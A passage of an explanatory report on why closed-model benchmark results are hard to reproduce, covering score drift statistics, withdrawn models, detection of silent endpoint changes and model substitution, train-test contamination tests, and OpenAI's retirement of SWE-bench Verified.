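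These figures don't show how often models fail at easy questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept a seed question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four attempts. This excluded the easy questions that models always get right. Visual perception also accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. The stricter measure requires success on reworded questions as well as repeated ones, so it combines random variation with sensitivity to wording.

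### A four-point drop on 200 questions

Suppose an evaluator asks a closed model the same 200 questions in March and in May. The model gets 168 right in March and 160 in May, so its score falls from 84% to 80%. This drop does not by itself show that the company has made the model worse.

A rough check is to treat the two runs as independent samples. The standard error of the difference between them is

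$$\sqrt{\frac{0.84 \times 0.16}{200} + \frac{0.80 \times 0.20}{200}} \approx 0.038$$

or 3.8 percentage points. The drop of 4 points is barely larger than one standard error, and chance alone would produce a difference at least that big about 30% of the time.

This check is too cautious, however. It allows for the possibility that one run happened to get harder questions, which is impossible here because both runs used the same ones. It is better to compare the runs question by question. Say that 14 questions went from right to wrong, 6 went from wrong to right, and the other 180 stayed as they were. If nothing about the model has changed, each question that flipped was equally likely to flip in either direction, so the 20 flips are like 20 tosses of a fair coin. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 14 to 6 is

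$$p = 2\sum_{k=14}^{20} \binom{20}{k}\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{20} \approx 0.12$$

This does not show a real change at the usual threshold of 0.05 either. A split of 15 to 5 would have narrowly met it, with a $p$ of about 0.04.

The evaluator can't conclude that the model stayed the same, because a real decline of four points would often produce this result. More runs would settle the question. If about 20 flips is normal between two runs of an unchanged model, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 2.2 points ($\sqrt{20}/200$). Averaging five runs in March and five in May would reduce that to 1 point, and a 4-point drop would then be hard to attribute to chance. Spreading the runs over different times of day would also help, because server traffic affects the rounding.

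The question-by-question test needs item-level data, so nobody can apply it to a published average. The evaluator also has to do enough runs in March, because the March version may no longer exist by May.

### Eighteen studies with code, none fully reproduced

*Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance* helps show how much withdrawals like that of Codex matter compared with other obstacles to reproducing results. For the paper, a team led by Florian Angermeir collected 85 papers from two leading software engineering conferences in 2024, all of which used language models. Of these, 69 used OpenAI's models, and 18 of the 69 came with code and data that looked complete. The team managed to run only five of the 18. It repeated each experiment up to 30 times, or until the cost reached $500, and reproduced two of the five papers in part and none in full.

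Most of the obstacles were missing files, bugs in the code, or missing records of which versions of other software had been used. Withdrawn models were the only obstacle specific to commercial models, and they affected at least four of the 18 studies. One of the five studies that did run had used a withdrawn Codex model, code-davinci-002, for most of its experiments, so the team could repeat only the rest.

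In *Large Language Models for Software Engineering*, Siddiq, Islam-Gomes and colleagues (2025) found similar gaps in 640 papers. They also found that the badges conferences award for sharing code often show that the code exists but do not guarantee that it works.

The five studies that ran are also weaker evidence of changing models than they might seem. One reported that GPT-4 translated 79.9% of Python programs correctly into other programming languages. In 15 new runs, the team never got above 56%. That gap is far too large to be random variation between runs. But the original paper said only "GPT-4", so the team had to guess the version and rebuild the software that ran the translated programs. The new result could differ because of the model version, the rebuilt software or a mistake in either study. Naming the exact version would have ruled out the first of these causes.

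A successful reproduction can be just as uninformative. A study of security flaws reported that 75.2% of the flaws GPT-3.5 flagged in one setup were real. In the team's 30 reproduction runs, this figure ranged from 50% to 82%. The original result therefore counts as reproduced, but so would almost any figure in that range. The team advises treating this success with caution.

### Ten models gone by August

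Sarkar's study lost more models than the four endpoints that vanished from its ranking. Sarkar took the main measurements between May 30 and June 11, 2026. When Sarkar checked on August 17, ten of the 15 models named in the study were gone, withdrawn on June 16 and July 15. The service gave a retirement date for each, so this was not a temporary fault. These were open-weight models, so others can in principle still run them, but outsiders have no copy of a retired closed model.

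The same study shows how an evaluator's own software can create a false finding about a model. An earlier version had reported that models from DeepSeek and Zhipu, two Chinese companies, were "structurally inaccessible". Sarkar later noticed that the program sending the requests stopped waiting after 60 seconds and recorded any slower answer as a failed connection. Models that reason at length can take longer, and one of the 11 current models Sarkar timed took 77.7 seconds. One of the supposedly inaccessible Zhipu models had also replied successfully five times. Sarkar withdrew the claim but could not confirm that the time limit had caused the failures, because the models had already been retired.

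Even the saved answers could give different results. Sarkar had tested some combinations of model and prompt more than once and needed a rule for choosing which measurements to use. The 35 perfect matches in 127 combinations come from one reasonable rule, and another gives 26. A reader comparing the two figures could easily mistake the difference for a change in the models.

### Eighteen months of band-gap predictions

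Few people have tested the same closed models with the same questions over a long period. Venugopal, Mahjoubi and Olivetti (2026), in *Probing Materials Knowledge in LLMs*, did so for 18 months, up to December 2025. Using the same prompts and test materials throughout, they asked OpenAI's models to predict each material's band gap, the energy in electronvolts (eV) needed to free an electron so that it can carry current. They measured error with the root mean square error, a kind of average that gives extra weight to large mistakes.

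| Model | Average error over 18 months | Largest deviation from that average |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.3 eV | 9% |
| A GPT model fine-tuned for the task | 0.84 eV | 13% |
| GPT-3.5 | 2.4 eV | 19% |
| GPT-4o | 1.9 eV | 43% |

For GPT-4o, 43% is about 0.8 eV. Venugopal and colleagues attribute the shift in performance to a change to the endpoint on November 20, 2024, and report that it happened within a single day. If a researcher had screened half of a set of materials before that date and half after it, the two sets of predictions would not have been comparable.

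The smaller deviations are harder to interpret. Venugopal and colleagues used a temperature of 0.1 and took the most common of ten predictions for each material, which should remove much, but not all, of the random variation. A deviation of 9% could therefore come from an unannounced update, leftover randomness or both. A changed score also doesn't necessarily mean that a model has become better or worse at something, as a 2023 dispute over GPT-4 and prime numbers showed.

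### When the grader changes

A closed model that serves as the grader can change too, and the score then moves even though the answers are exactly the same.

For years, researchers measured how often language models produce abusive text by sending the output to Perspective API, a free Google service that scores text for toxicity. Google retrains the system from time to time. Many papers took older models' scores from earlier publications and compared them with fresh scores for their own models, so the scores came from different versions of the service. In 2023, Luiza Pozzobon and colleagues used a newer version to rescore the output of all the models in HELM, a large public benchmark from Stanford University, and the ranking of the models changed.

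They could discover this only because the original outputs still existed. An evaluator who keeps every answer can mark old and new ones together with the same version of the grader, which removes the grader's drift from the comparison. It also helps to keep a few hundred hand-marked answers. If the grader's marks start to differ from the human ones more often, the grader has probably changed.

### What a version name and a date secure

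Companies often offer a model under a general name, such as gpt-4o, and under dated names, such as gpt-4o-2024-05-13. The general name can switch to a newer version from one day to the next. A dated name refers to a pinned version, which is supposed to stay the same. Using a pinned version is the easiest protection against unannounced updates, and it lets anyone repeating the test know which model to request. Ten of the 18 studies with code that Angermeir's team examined had not specified a pinned version.

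Pinning a model version doesn't guarantee the same result later. According to *Reflections*, OpenAI promises about pinned models that "we won't make changes that impact the outputs". The team wanted to test that promise but couldn't, because too few of the studies had used pinned versions. Even if OpenAI keeps it, outputs will still vary between requests because of sampling and rounding. The promise also covers only the model, but an evaluator scores the whole served system, and a stricter filter can lower that score, as probably happened with Claude Fable 5. A pinned version is also available only until the company retires it.

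Knowing the date of a test can help explain why a repeat came out differently, though it does not make the test repeatable. Venugopal and colleagues could link GPT-4o's jump to a particular change to the endpoint because they knew when they had run each test. Readers can also tell from a date that a ranking may describe models that no longer exist, and Sarkar recommends dating every leaderboard.

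Saved answers remain available even after a company retires the model that produced them. Later evaluators who suspect an unannounced change to a model can ask it the same questions again and test whether the new answers differ from the saved ones by more than chance would explain.

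## Detecting from outside that a served model has changed

An unchanged model can give different answers to the same prompt, so an evaluator who suspects a change has to test whether the old and new answers come from the same distribution. Statisticians call this a two-sample test, and *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) develops a version for language models.

Their test measures how much answers resemble each other. Let $k$ be the number of positions at which two answers to the same prompt have the same character. If the model is unchanged, an old answer should resemble a new one about as closely as two old answers, or two new ones, resemble each other. The test statistic is

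$$D = \bar{k}_{\text{old,old}} + \bar{k}_{\text{new,new}} - 2\,\bar{k}_{\text{old,new}}$$

where each bar means an average over pairs of answers. To find out whether $D$ is larger than chance would make it, the evaluator shuffles all the answers together, deals them into two random groups of the original sizes and computes $D$ again. After many shuffles, the p-value is the share of random deals with a $D$ at least as large as the real one. This is called a permutation test.

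### The endpoint's own past, or a copy of the model

The reference answers can come from the same endpoint at an earlier date. This works for any closed model, but it can show only that the endpoint has changed. Showing that the endpoint serves the model it is supposed to serve requires reference answers from a copy that the evaluator runs, which requires the weights.

Gao and colleagues used Meta's published weights to check 31 endpoints at nine companies that offered Llama models in the summer of 2024. Eleven of the endpoints gave answers distributed differently from those of Meta's weights. Perplexity's endpoints failed every test, and its version of one small Llama model was about as far from Meta's as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. If Perplexity had served that version from the start, nobody could have detected the difference by comparing its answers only with its own earlier ones.

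Some closed models are available from more than one company. Anthropic and Amazon both offer Claude, for example, so an evaluator can compare the two endpoints. A difference would show that the companies don't serve the model identically, but not which endpoint differs from the model Anthropic originally tested.

Continuous monitoring of an endpoint also produces false alarms. A test that wrongly flags an unchanged model 5% of the time would do so about 438 times a year if it ran every hour. Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, avoid this by accumulating evidence over successive checks and declaring a change only when the total passes a threshold. Each check takes 800 short requests. When they altered a model on their own server, the system usually detected the change at the next check. The exception was a reduction in temperature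 from 0.7 to 0.6, which took 18 checks to detect.

### Logprob tracking

Watching many endpoints around the clock is expensive if each check takes hundreds of requests. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) use one very short request at a time. They send the single letter "x", ask for one token in reply, and record the logprobs that the API returns for the most likely first tokens. These vary a little between identical requests because of rounding, so a difference between two readings doesn't prove that the model has changed.

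The method therefore collects $N$ readings from each of two periods and averages the logprob of each token within each period. If $\bar{a}_i$ and $\bar{b}_i$ are the two averages for token $i$, and $n$ tokens appear in the readings, the test statistic is the mean absolute difference:

$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \left|\bar{a}_i - \bar{b}_i\right|$$

Suppose an evaluator takes four readings in March and four in May, and the API lists the same three tokens every time:

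| First token | Average logprob in March | Average logprob in May | Absolute difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hello | −0.50 | −0.60 | 0.10 |
| It | −1.60 | −1.40 | 0.20 |
| The | −2.30 | −2.45 | 0.15 |

The mean of the last column is $S = 0.15$. Suppose every reading was within 0.01 of its average. There are 70 ways to divide the eight readings into two groups of four. Swapping one March reading with one May reading halves the gap between the groups, so $S$ falls to about 0.075, and swapping two of each brings it close to zero. Only the real division and the same division with the labels swapped give 0.15, so the p-value is $2/70$, or about 0.03.

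These numbers mean that the probability of "It" rose from 20% to 25%. An evaluator who saw only text would need more than a thousand answers from each month to have a good chance of noticing the change.

An API returns logprobs for only the top few tokens, so a token may be missing from some readings. The method gives a missing token the lowest logprob returned in that reading, because its true value cannot be higher.

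To measure how small a change logprob tracking can detect, Chauvin and colleagues made 58 altered versions of each of five small open models by training them a little further, deleting some of their weights or adding noise. They compared the method with Gao and colleagues' test and with a quiz of 100 algebra questions. The table gives the probability that an altered model gets a higher test statistic than an unaltered one (0.5 is no better than guessing) and the cost of sampling hourly for a year at GPT-4.1 prices.

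| Method | Altered model scores higher | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Logprob tracking | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Gao and colleagues' test | 0.670 | $146 |
| Algebra quiz | 0.878 | $332 |

Logprob tracking and the quiz have overlapping margins of error, so the difference in their overall accuracy is less certain than the difference in cost. But logprob tracking is clearly better at detecting very small changes, such as a single step of further training. The $0.14 pays for one request an hour, so collecting 24 readings takes a day.

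### Thirty-seven suspected changes

Chauvin and colleagues then watched 189 endpoints from 10 providers for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints. Every hour, they compared two adjacent sets of 24 readings. They used thresholds on $S$ rather than p-values, flagging a change only if $S$ was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average for that endpoint. An $S$ of 1.0 means the tokens' probabilities typically changed by a factor of 2.7. This rule would have missed the change in the example above, which had an $S$ of 0.15, so the 37 probably leave out many smaller changes.

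Nobody outside the companies knows how many of the 37 were real. When the team asked about some early cases, xAI and Fireworks did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details. Nebius added that it makes changes regularly.

Of the 37 suspected changes, 34 were on open-weight models, partly because most of the endpoints served such models. The rate of suspected changes also differed between providers. OpenAI's and xAI's endpoints, which serve their own closed models, had one in 9.7 endpoint-years of monitoring (an endpoint-year is one endpoint watched for a year). The other providers' endpoints had 36 in 33.1 endpoint-years, about ten times the rate.

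The results also offer some evidence that OpenAI has kept its promise not to make changes that affect the output of pinned models, which Angermeir's team could not test. The monitor found no change in the pinned version gpt-4o-2024-08-06 between June and December 2025, but it would have missed any change that was small or did not affect the reply to "x".

The main obstacle to using logprob tracking more widely is that few APIs return logprobs. Chauvin and colleagues sent requests to all 813 endpoints listed on OpenRouter. Of the 710 that answered, only 164 (23%) returned logprobs, including endpoints for GPT-4.1 and xAI's models. Companies can also unintentionally make the method more expensive, as OpenAI did on September 24, 2025, when it began requiring at least 16 output tokens from GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, although not on its own API.

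### Prompts that leave the model undecided

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, February 2026) describes a successor that needs only text. The method searches for prompts after which the two most likely next tokens are almost exactly tied. At temperature zero, most prompts produce the same first token every time, even after a slight change to the model. When two tokens are nearly tied, rounding determines which one comes out, so the answer varies. Even a tiny change to the model can break the tie, and then one token appears every time.

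Such prompts are easy to find. The evaluator sends many one-token prompts three times each at temperature zero and keeps those that get more than one answer. This worked for 73% of 131 inexpensive endpoints with a thousand candidate prompts, and for 78% with more prompts and extra effort on reasoning models.

The evaluator then sends each chosen prompt 50 times to measure how often each token comes first. In every later check, the evaluator sends five prompts three times each and compares the new frequencies with the original ones. One prompt would not be enough, because even if two tokens are still equally likely, all three answers will agree a quarter of the time by chance, which looks the same as one token having become more likely.

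The team monitored 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. One matches a publicly announced change on January 29, when Together AI began sending requests for an older Mistral model to a different, larger one. Most of the 37 suspected changes have weaker evidence because they lack such an independent record. Hourly checks would cost about $0.52 per endpoint per year, although most of these endpoints were cheap.

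The method can work on closed models. The search found dozens of near-ties in Claude Sonnet 4.5 on Anthropic's own API, but none in nearly 15,000 requests to the same model on Amazon's. Some newer closed models are harder to monitor this way because they no longer accept a temperature of zero, and near-ties are less informative at higher temperatures. The evaluator also has to see the first token the model produces, so the team had to give up on two endpoints that hid the model's reasoning, as many closed models do.

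### When only some requests go to another model

A change may affect only a fraction of requests. Chauvin and colleagues mention faults in Anthropic's infrastructure in 2025 that made Claude's answers worse and went undetected for weeks. At their peak, the faults affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. A dishonest provider could also send some requests to a cheaper model and charge for the better one.

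Tests that compare whole batches of answers are weak at detecting a substitute model that supplies only some of the answers. If it supplies one answer in ten, the average answer shifts a tenth as far as it would with a complete replacement. Gao and colleagues' $D$ is a squared distance, so it falls to a hundredth of its value under complete replacement.

Honest providers serve the same model with different temperatures, repetition penalties and cutoffs for excluding unlikely tokens. They may also add a system prompt, and they often document none of this. An auditor who compares an endpoint with only one standard setup can therefore mistake an ordinary choice of settings for fraud.

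*API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a changed temperature from a substituted model by the pattern each leaves in a batch of answers. A different temperature makes all the answers a little more or less predictable, while a substitute model affects only the answers it generates, some of which contain words that the advertised model would hardly ever produce.

The auditor sends 200 ordinary prompts once each, then runs a local copy of the advertised model to score every answer. For the token at position $t$, the surprisal $s_t$ is the negative of its logprob at temperature $T$. The model's own probabilities also give the surprisal to expect at that position, $H_t$, and its variance, $\sigma_t^2$. The score for the answer is

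$$z(T) = \frac{\sum_t \left(s_t - H_t\right)}{\sqrt{\sum_t \sigma_t^2}}$$

A score near zero is typical of the advertised model, and a high positive score means that the answer is surprising.

Next, the auditor finds the temperature $T$ that brings the sum of the 200 scores closest to zero. If the provider uses 0.7 and the auditor starts from 1, nearly all the answers will look too predictable, and lowering $T$ corrects their scores together. A few answers from another model have little effect on the fitted temperature. In one test, replacing a tenth of the answers moved it only from 0.50 to 0.57, so the replacements still stood out.

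Finally, the auditor counts the answers that score above 3. To set a limit on this count, Mei and colleagues ran the advertised model locally in 16 to 19 legitimate setups. For each setup, they found the count that honest batches exceeded no more than 5% of the time, and they used the highest of these counts as the limit. For long answers from the Qwen model in the study, the limit was 5 in 200. With 10% substitution, about 20 of the 200 answers come from the other model, and the audit detects the substitution if at least six answers score above 3.

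The table shows the results when one answer in ten came from a closely related model. Short answers had at most 30 tokens and a fixed temperature, while long ones had up to 400 tokens and the provider's usual settings.

| Advertised model and answers | Highest false-alarm rate at any plain honest endpoint | Chance of detecting 10% substitution with 200 requests |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, short | 3.5% | 33% |
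| Qwen3.8-27B, long | 0.2% | 69% |
| Gemma-4-31B, short | 0.3% | 89% |
| Gemma-4-31B, long | 6.9% | 100% |

The false-alarm rates come from 26 endpoints that Mei and colleagues classed as honest based on the providers' documentation and a short check of their settings. If a provider was secretly using a substitute on any of these endpoints, the alarms for that endpoint were correct. The audit had at least a 69% chance of success in 13 of the 16 combinations of substitute and answer type.

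The audit rarely detected the substitution when the substitute was the previous Qwen release, served from its developer's own platform, and the answers were long. The detection rate was zero at 10% substitution and never rose above 7%, even with 400 requests and a quarter of the answers replaced. When a different company served the same release, the audit detected it 69% of the time, so how a substitute is served can matter as much for detection as which model it is.

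A test that must allow for legitimate variation can miss real substitutions, as an earlier method shows. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) ranks one answer from the API among 100 answers from a local copy, by how likely the words are under the local model. If the models are the same, every rank is equally likely. In the paper's own experiments, the test reliably detected hidden system prompts and complete replacements. But when Mei and colleagues required it to accept all their legitimate setups, it never detected 10% substitution on the short answers, and neither did Gao and colleagues' test.

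The setups an audit accepts as legitimate also affect which providers it judges honest. Qwen's developer uses settings that discourage repetition on its own endpoint. When Mei and colleagues removed such settings from the legitimate list, their audit flagged that endpoint 27% of the time.

An outsider cannot use API-TAIL or the rank-based test on a closed model, because both need the weights. A company could run them on its own service, or let an auditor do so. Customers can only compare the endpoint's current outputs with its earlier ones, which will not reveal a substitution that began before their first sample.

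### What a positive result means

A positive result shows that the outputs have changed, but not why. In December 2025, Leshin and colleagues' monitor flagged a model served by the company Parasail, which confirmed that it had moved to another hardware provider after a machine failed. The weights may have been the same. Zhu and colleagues found that Gao and colleagues' test flagged one endpoint in every trial because its answers lacked a leading space. With the space restored, the test flagged the endpoint in 21% of trials.

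Evaluators can try to narrow down the cause by checking whether the new answers match another known model. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) identifies models from the distribution of their one-token answers, which works because language models are bad at answering randomly and have characteristic preferences. A match could reveal that the model was replaced, but this method would not explain a subtler change to the original model.

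Detecting a change also doesn't show that the answers got worse. Gao and colleagues compared the distance between pairs of endpoints with the difference in their accuracy on programming problems, and distance explained only about 39% of the variation in that difference. Some pairs were far apart because they gave different wrong answers.

*Ventor-QTest* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) found an even weaker connection on science questions. Six other companies' versions of a DeepSeek model all differed significantly from DeepSeek's official API, but the size of the difference had little detectable relation to accuracy on GPQA Diamond. Long tasks may be more sensitive. The endpoint with the most extreme occasional deviations passed 82.6% of the programming tasks that required the least output and 13.6% of those that required the most. But long tasks tend to be harder for any model, and the gap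 between this endpoint and the others did not grow steadily with length, so the deviations may not have caused the drop.

An audit that finds no change may have missed one. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) reports that its audit's ability to detect a cheaper, lower-precision version depends on the prompts and the model. Prompts matter even more when the change is outside the model. A prompt containing only the letter "x" was unlikely to trigger the classifier that Anthropic added to Fable 5 in July 2026, so a monitor that used only such prompts could have missed the change behind Fable's lower debugging score.

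An evaluator who wants to compare scores from March and May should therefore include some prompts that resemble the benchmark in the monitor. If the monitor raises an alarm between the two dates, the next step is to rerun the benchmark and compare the results question by question, since only that can show whether the change affected the score.

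## Training data the evaluator cannot see

Even if rerunning a benchmark gives the same score, that score can be misleading, because the model may have trained on the questions. *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (Zhang, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) defines train-test overlap as the extent to which a test's data appears in the model's training data. Many authors call it contamination.

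Zhang and colleagues describe three ways benchmark material can get into a model's training data. Benchmark developers often post their questions online, where AI companies collect training text. They also build questions from material that was already public, such as Wikipedia articles. And evaluators send questions to closed models through APIs, so the companies may store them and train later models on them, even if the benchmark was never published. A harness usually sends only the questions, but if it uses a closed model as the grader, it often sends the answer key as well.

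### Degrees of overlap

Suppose a test asks, "How many grams of water form when 4 grams of hydrogen burn?" The answer is 36. The training data could overlap with this item in several ways:

| Form of overlap | What the training data contains | What the model can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Question and answer, word for word | The question, followed by "36" | The answer |
| Question only | The question in a list of exercises without solutions | The wording, but not the answer |
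| Paraphrase | "Burning 4 g of hydrogen produces what mass of water? 36 g" | The answer, although a search for the original wording would miss this text |
| Same template | The same question about 10 grams, with the answer 90 | How to solve questions of this type |

*Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) uses "semantic duplicate" for training text that is worded differently from a test item but teaches everything needed to solve it. Semantic duplicates include paraphrases and some questions from the same template. Translation can also disguise overlap between training and test data, which *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation* (2026) studies in Arabic texts.

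The last row of the table may not be a problem, because a model that has learned from exercises how to calculate the mass of water has learned some chemistry. But the score is misleading if the practice helps only with questions in the benchmark's style, because people will read the score as a measure of ability in chemistry generally.

### What right and wrong answers could mean

An evaluator who can't see the training data can't tell from a right answer alone whether the model worked it out or recalled it. The cause of a wrong answer is just as unclear, as when the model said the bridge in the first section opened in 1931 instead of 1913.

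When the training data says little about a subject, a model may answer from a pattern instead. In *What's in a Name?*, Mo, Yang and colleagues (2026) invented drug names with real endings, such as "dimicillin", and found that models often treated them as real drugs of the class the ending suggests. Relying on such patterns can also cause errors about real drugs. Asked about antazoline, a small Olmo model described how naphazoline, which has the same ending, works. An evaluator who saw only that answer could easily blame a false statement in the training data.

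Outdated training text may also cause wrong answers. *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge* (2026) classifies answers about revised medical guidelines by type of error, such as keeping the old advice or mixing it with the new. These categories don't identify the cause of an error. The new guideline may be missing from the training data, or it may be there but outnumbered by older pages that contradict it.

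A model's published cutoff, the date when its developer stopped gathering training data, does not establish how recent the model's knowledge of a given source is. *Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) estimated how up to date models' knowledge of particular sources was and found that these "effective cutoffs" often differed drastically from the published ones. *LLMLagBench* (2025) found several models with more than one partial cutoff, possibly because different stages of training used data from different periods. Asking the model for its cutoff is unreliable because it may name a date that is too early.

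### Completing a test item

Researchers have devised several ways to check for test items in training data they cannot see. The simplest is to give the model the beginning of a test item and ask for the rest. If the model continues word for word, and the wording is too distinctive to guess, the text was almost certainly in its training data.

In *Uncovering the Tells*, Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues (2026) tested 11 open models with known training data. They gave each model the first 50 tokens of a document and counted how many of the next 50 it got right before its first mistake. On average, a dataset from the training data had a 0.73 probability of scoring higher than one from outside it, where guessing would give 0.5. For the two OLMo models, the probabilities were only 0.53 and 0.54.

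When this test fails, it usually misses overlap, because a model can learn from a passage without being able to reproduce it word for word. A company can also train a model not to reveal its training text. Less often, the test finds overlap where there is none, mainly with formulaic text that a model can complete without having seen it.

Lau and colleagues developed a more sensitive test, in which a model predicts the next token of a passage twice, once from the passage alone and once with extracts from three similar documents placed before it. The extracts usually improve the predictions if the passage is new to the model, but are more likely to make them worse if the model has memorised it. For one patent text in a model's training data, the extracts corrected 2 predictions and spoiled 11. For a patent text from 2025 that was not in the training data, they corrected 10 and spoiled 1. On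 the 11 open models, this test raised the probability from 0.73 to 0.95.

The test worked much less well on five models that companies serve through APIs. It needs prefill, which lets the tester write the start of the model's reply, and some companies have withdrawn prefill for newer models. Two Claude models still accepted it, but 93% of their replies addressed the tester instead of continuing the passage. For the other three models, texts that were probably in the training data scored close to texts from 2026.

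MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions that has been public for years, scored no higher than the 2026 texts for any of the five models. This is probably a false negative. Lau and colleagues point out that a strong model predicts familiar text almost perfectly with or without the extracts, so there are few changes to count.

### Published order against shuffled order

Zhang and colleagues also describe a test by Oren and colleagues that uses the order of a benchmark's questions. Benchmark files often list questions in an arbitrary order, so a model that has never seen the file should not assign that order a higher probability than any other. A model that trained on the file may have memorised the order.

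The tester computes the log probability of the whole file in its published order, then in $m$ random orders. If $b$ of the random orders are at least as probable as the published one, the p-value is

$$p = \frac{1+b}{1+m}$$

If the published order scores higher than all 99 shuffles, $p$ is 0.01. The test can therefore give strong evidence even if the model never reproduces a question verbatim.

The test will miss overlap if the developer shuffled the questions before training, or if the model saw them separately on different web pages. It may also require the model to have seen the file several times. It can give a false alarm if the published order was not arbitrary, for example if the questions were grouped by topic. A more basic obstacle with closed models is that the test needs the probability of text the tester supplies, while the logprobs that some APIs return are for the model's own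 output.

### Original questions against new ones

A third approach compares a model's score on the original questions with its score on new or altered ones of equal difficulty. If it does much better on the originals, it may have trained on them. The chemistry team in the first section would have reason to suspect this when the score dropped from 80 to 62. *LastingBench* (2025) describes a method called PaCoST, which pairs each original question with a similar new one and compares the model's confidence on the two instead of its score.

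This comparison can miss overlap that raises both scores. Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on half the items of a benchmark, then tested it on both halves. On MuSR, a set of reasoning puzzles in story form, accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points on both halves. An evaluator comparing them would have found no gap and might have concluded that the training data had not inflated the score. On MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, training on word-for-word copies raised accuracy by 17 points on the seen half and 9 on the unseen half. An evaluator would have detected the overlap from the 8-point gap but underestimated the 17-point gain by about half.

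Accuracy on related benchmarks mostly did not improve, so the models had probably learned something specific to each benchmark. This evidence is weaker for MuSR, because Olmo 3 scored close to chance on the benchmark Spiesberger and colleagues used for comparison.

The opposite mistake happens when the new questions are not equivalent to the old ones. Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, tested three statistical methods on 25 models. One, LLM Dataset Inference, compares the probabilities a model gives to a suspect dataset with those it gives to a dataset it was not trained on. When the two datasets were closely matched, the method was right in 28 of 32 cases. When they differed in style or content, it could wrongly indicate that the model had been trained on the suspect dataset.

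Across all three methods, only 201 of 335 results were correct, even with access to the models' token probabilities, which most evaluators of closed models don't have.

### Before and after the cutoff

A simple variant of the same comparison uses dates. Questions written after a model's cutoff can't be in its training data, so a sharp fall in accuracy at that date suggests that the model recalled the older answers. The best-known example is from 2023, after OpenAI had reported GPT-4's results on problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site. According to Zhang and colleagues, the model solved all 10 of the pre-2021 problems tried and none of the more recent ones.

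A drop that complete is hard to explain without overlap. Smaller drops are less convincing because the newer questions may be harder. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, warns that performance-based tests have to separate the effect of exposure from the effects of difficulty and prompt sensitivity. The test can also miss overlap if the model was trained on text newer than its published cutoff.

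Newer training methods have made overlap harder to detect in any of these ways. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) found that reinforcement learning, in which a model is rewarded for good answers, conceals the traces of earlier training on test questions. Advanced reasoning models trained on worked solutions to test questions showed barely any trace.

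### Why OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified was one of the most widely reported tests of programming ability when OpenAI stopped using it in February 2026. The company had created it in 2024 from an older benchmark, by having experts review 1,699 problems and keeping 500. Each problem gives the model a bug report from an open-source Python project and the code as it was before the fix. The model has to write a fix, and it succeeds if the code then passes tests that the model isn't shown.

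OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons for the decision. The first is that many of the tests were faulty. OpenAI audited 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs, with at least six engineers reviewing each one. They found serious faults in 59.4% of them, which is 82 problems, or 16% of the whole benchmark:

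- 49 had tests that were too narrow and rejected correct solutions. One required a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the bug report never mentioned.
- 26 had tests that were too wide and checked for things the problem did not ask for. In one, the tests covered three bugs but the description covered only one.
- 7 had other faults.

The second reason is train-test overlap. The projects and their fixes are public, and many companies train on public code. OpenAI first noticed the problem when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. One of these required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description did not specify. GPT-5.2's reasoning included the detail that the project had added this parameter in about version 4.1.

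The two problems make each other worse. If a task requires a name that the bug report doesn't mention, it is nearly impossible for a model that relies on the report but easy for one that has memorized the fix. The model that gets it wrong may therefore be the one that tried to solve the task instead of recalling the fix.

Those 31 tasks are worth 6.2 percentage points on a 500-task benchmark. The best published score had risen by about the same amount in the previous six months, from 74.9% to 80.9%. This doesn't show that recall produced the rise, because OpenAI describes only one of the 31 tasks in detail, and a model could guess some of the missing names.

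To look for overlap more widely, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every task. GPT-5 had the correct fix and 15 turns to get each model to reveal details of it. Another model checked that GPT-5 had not revealed too much in the strongest cases. OpenAI concluded that all three models had been trained on at least some of the problems and solutions.

Gemini's is the most convincing of the published examples. Given only a task's ID number, the model produced details of the bug report and the correct change to the code, including the line numbers. GPT-5.2 was given a hint containing most of the bug report's title, from which a good programmer could have guessed much of the fix. Claude exactly quoted a comment and several lines of code that the fix removed. These were in the project's public code before the fix, so the example is better evidence that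 Claude trained on the project than that it had seen the solution.

OpenAI did not publish how many tasks showed strong signs of overlap for each model, so nobody can use the results to correct old scores. It recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. The same procedure found fewer and milder cases there, and no model reproduced a complete fix. That is encouraging, but models can benefit from text that they can't recite. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, now labels the older benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

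### Searching Olmo's training data

When training data is open, evaluators can search it for the test questions. The best-known models that allow this are the Olmo family from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit research institute. Ai2's *Olmo 3* announced a fully open model in November 2025. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* followed in November 2026 with five smaller ones of up to 2.7 billion parameters.

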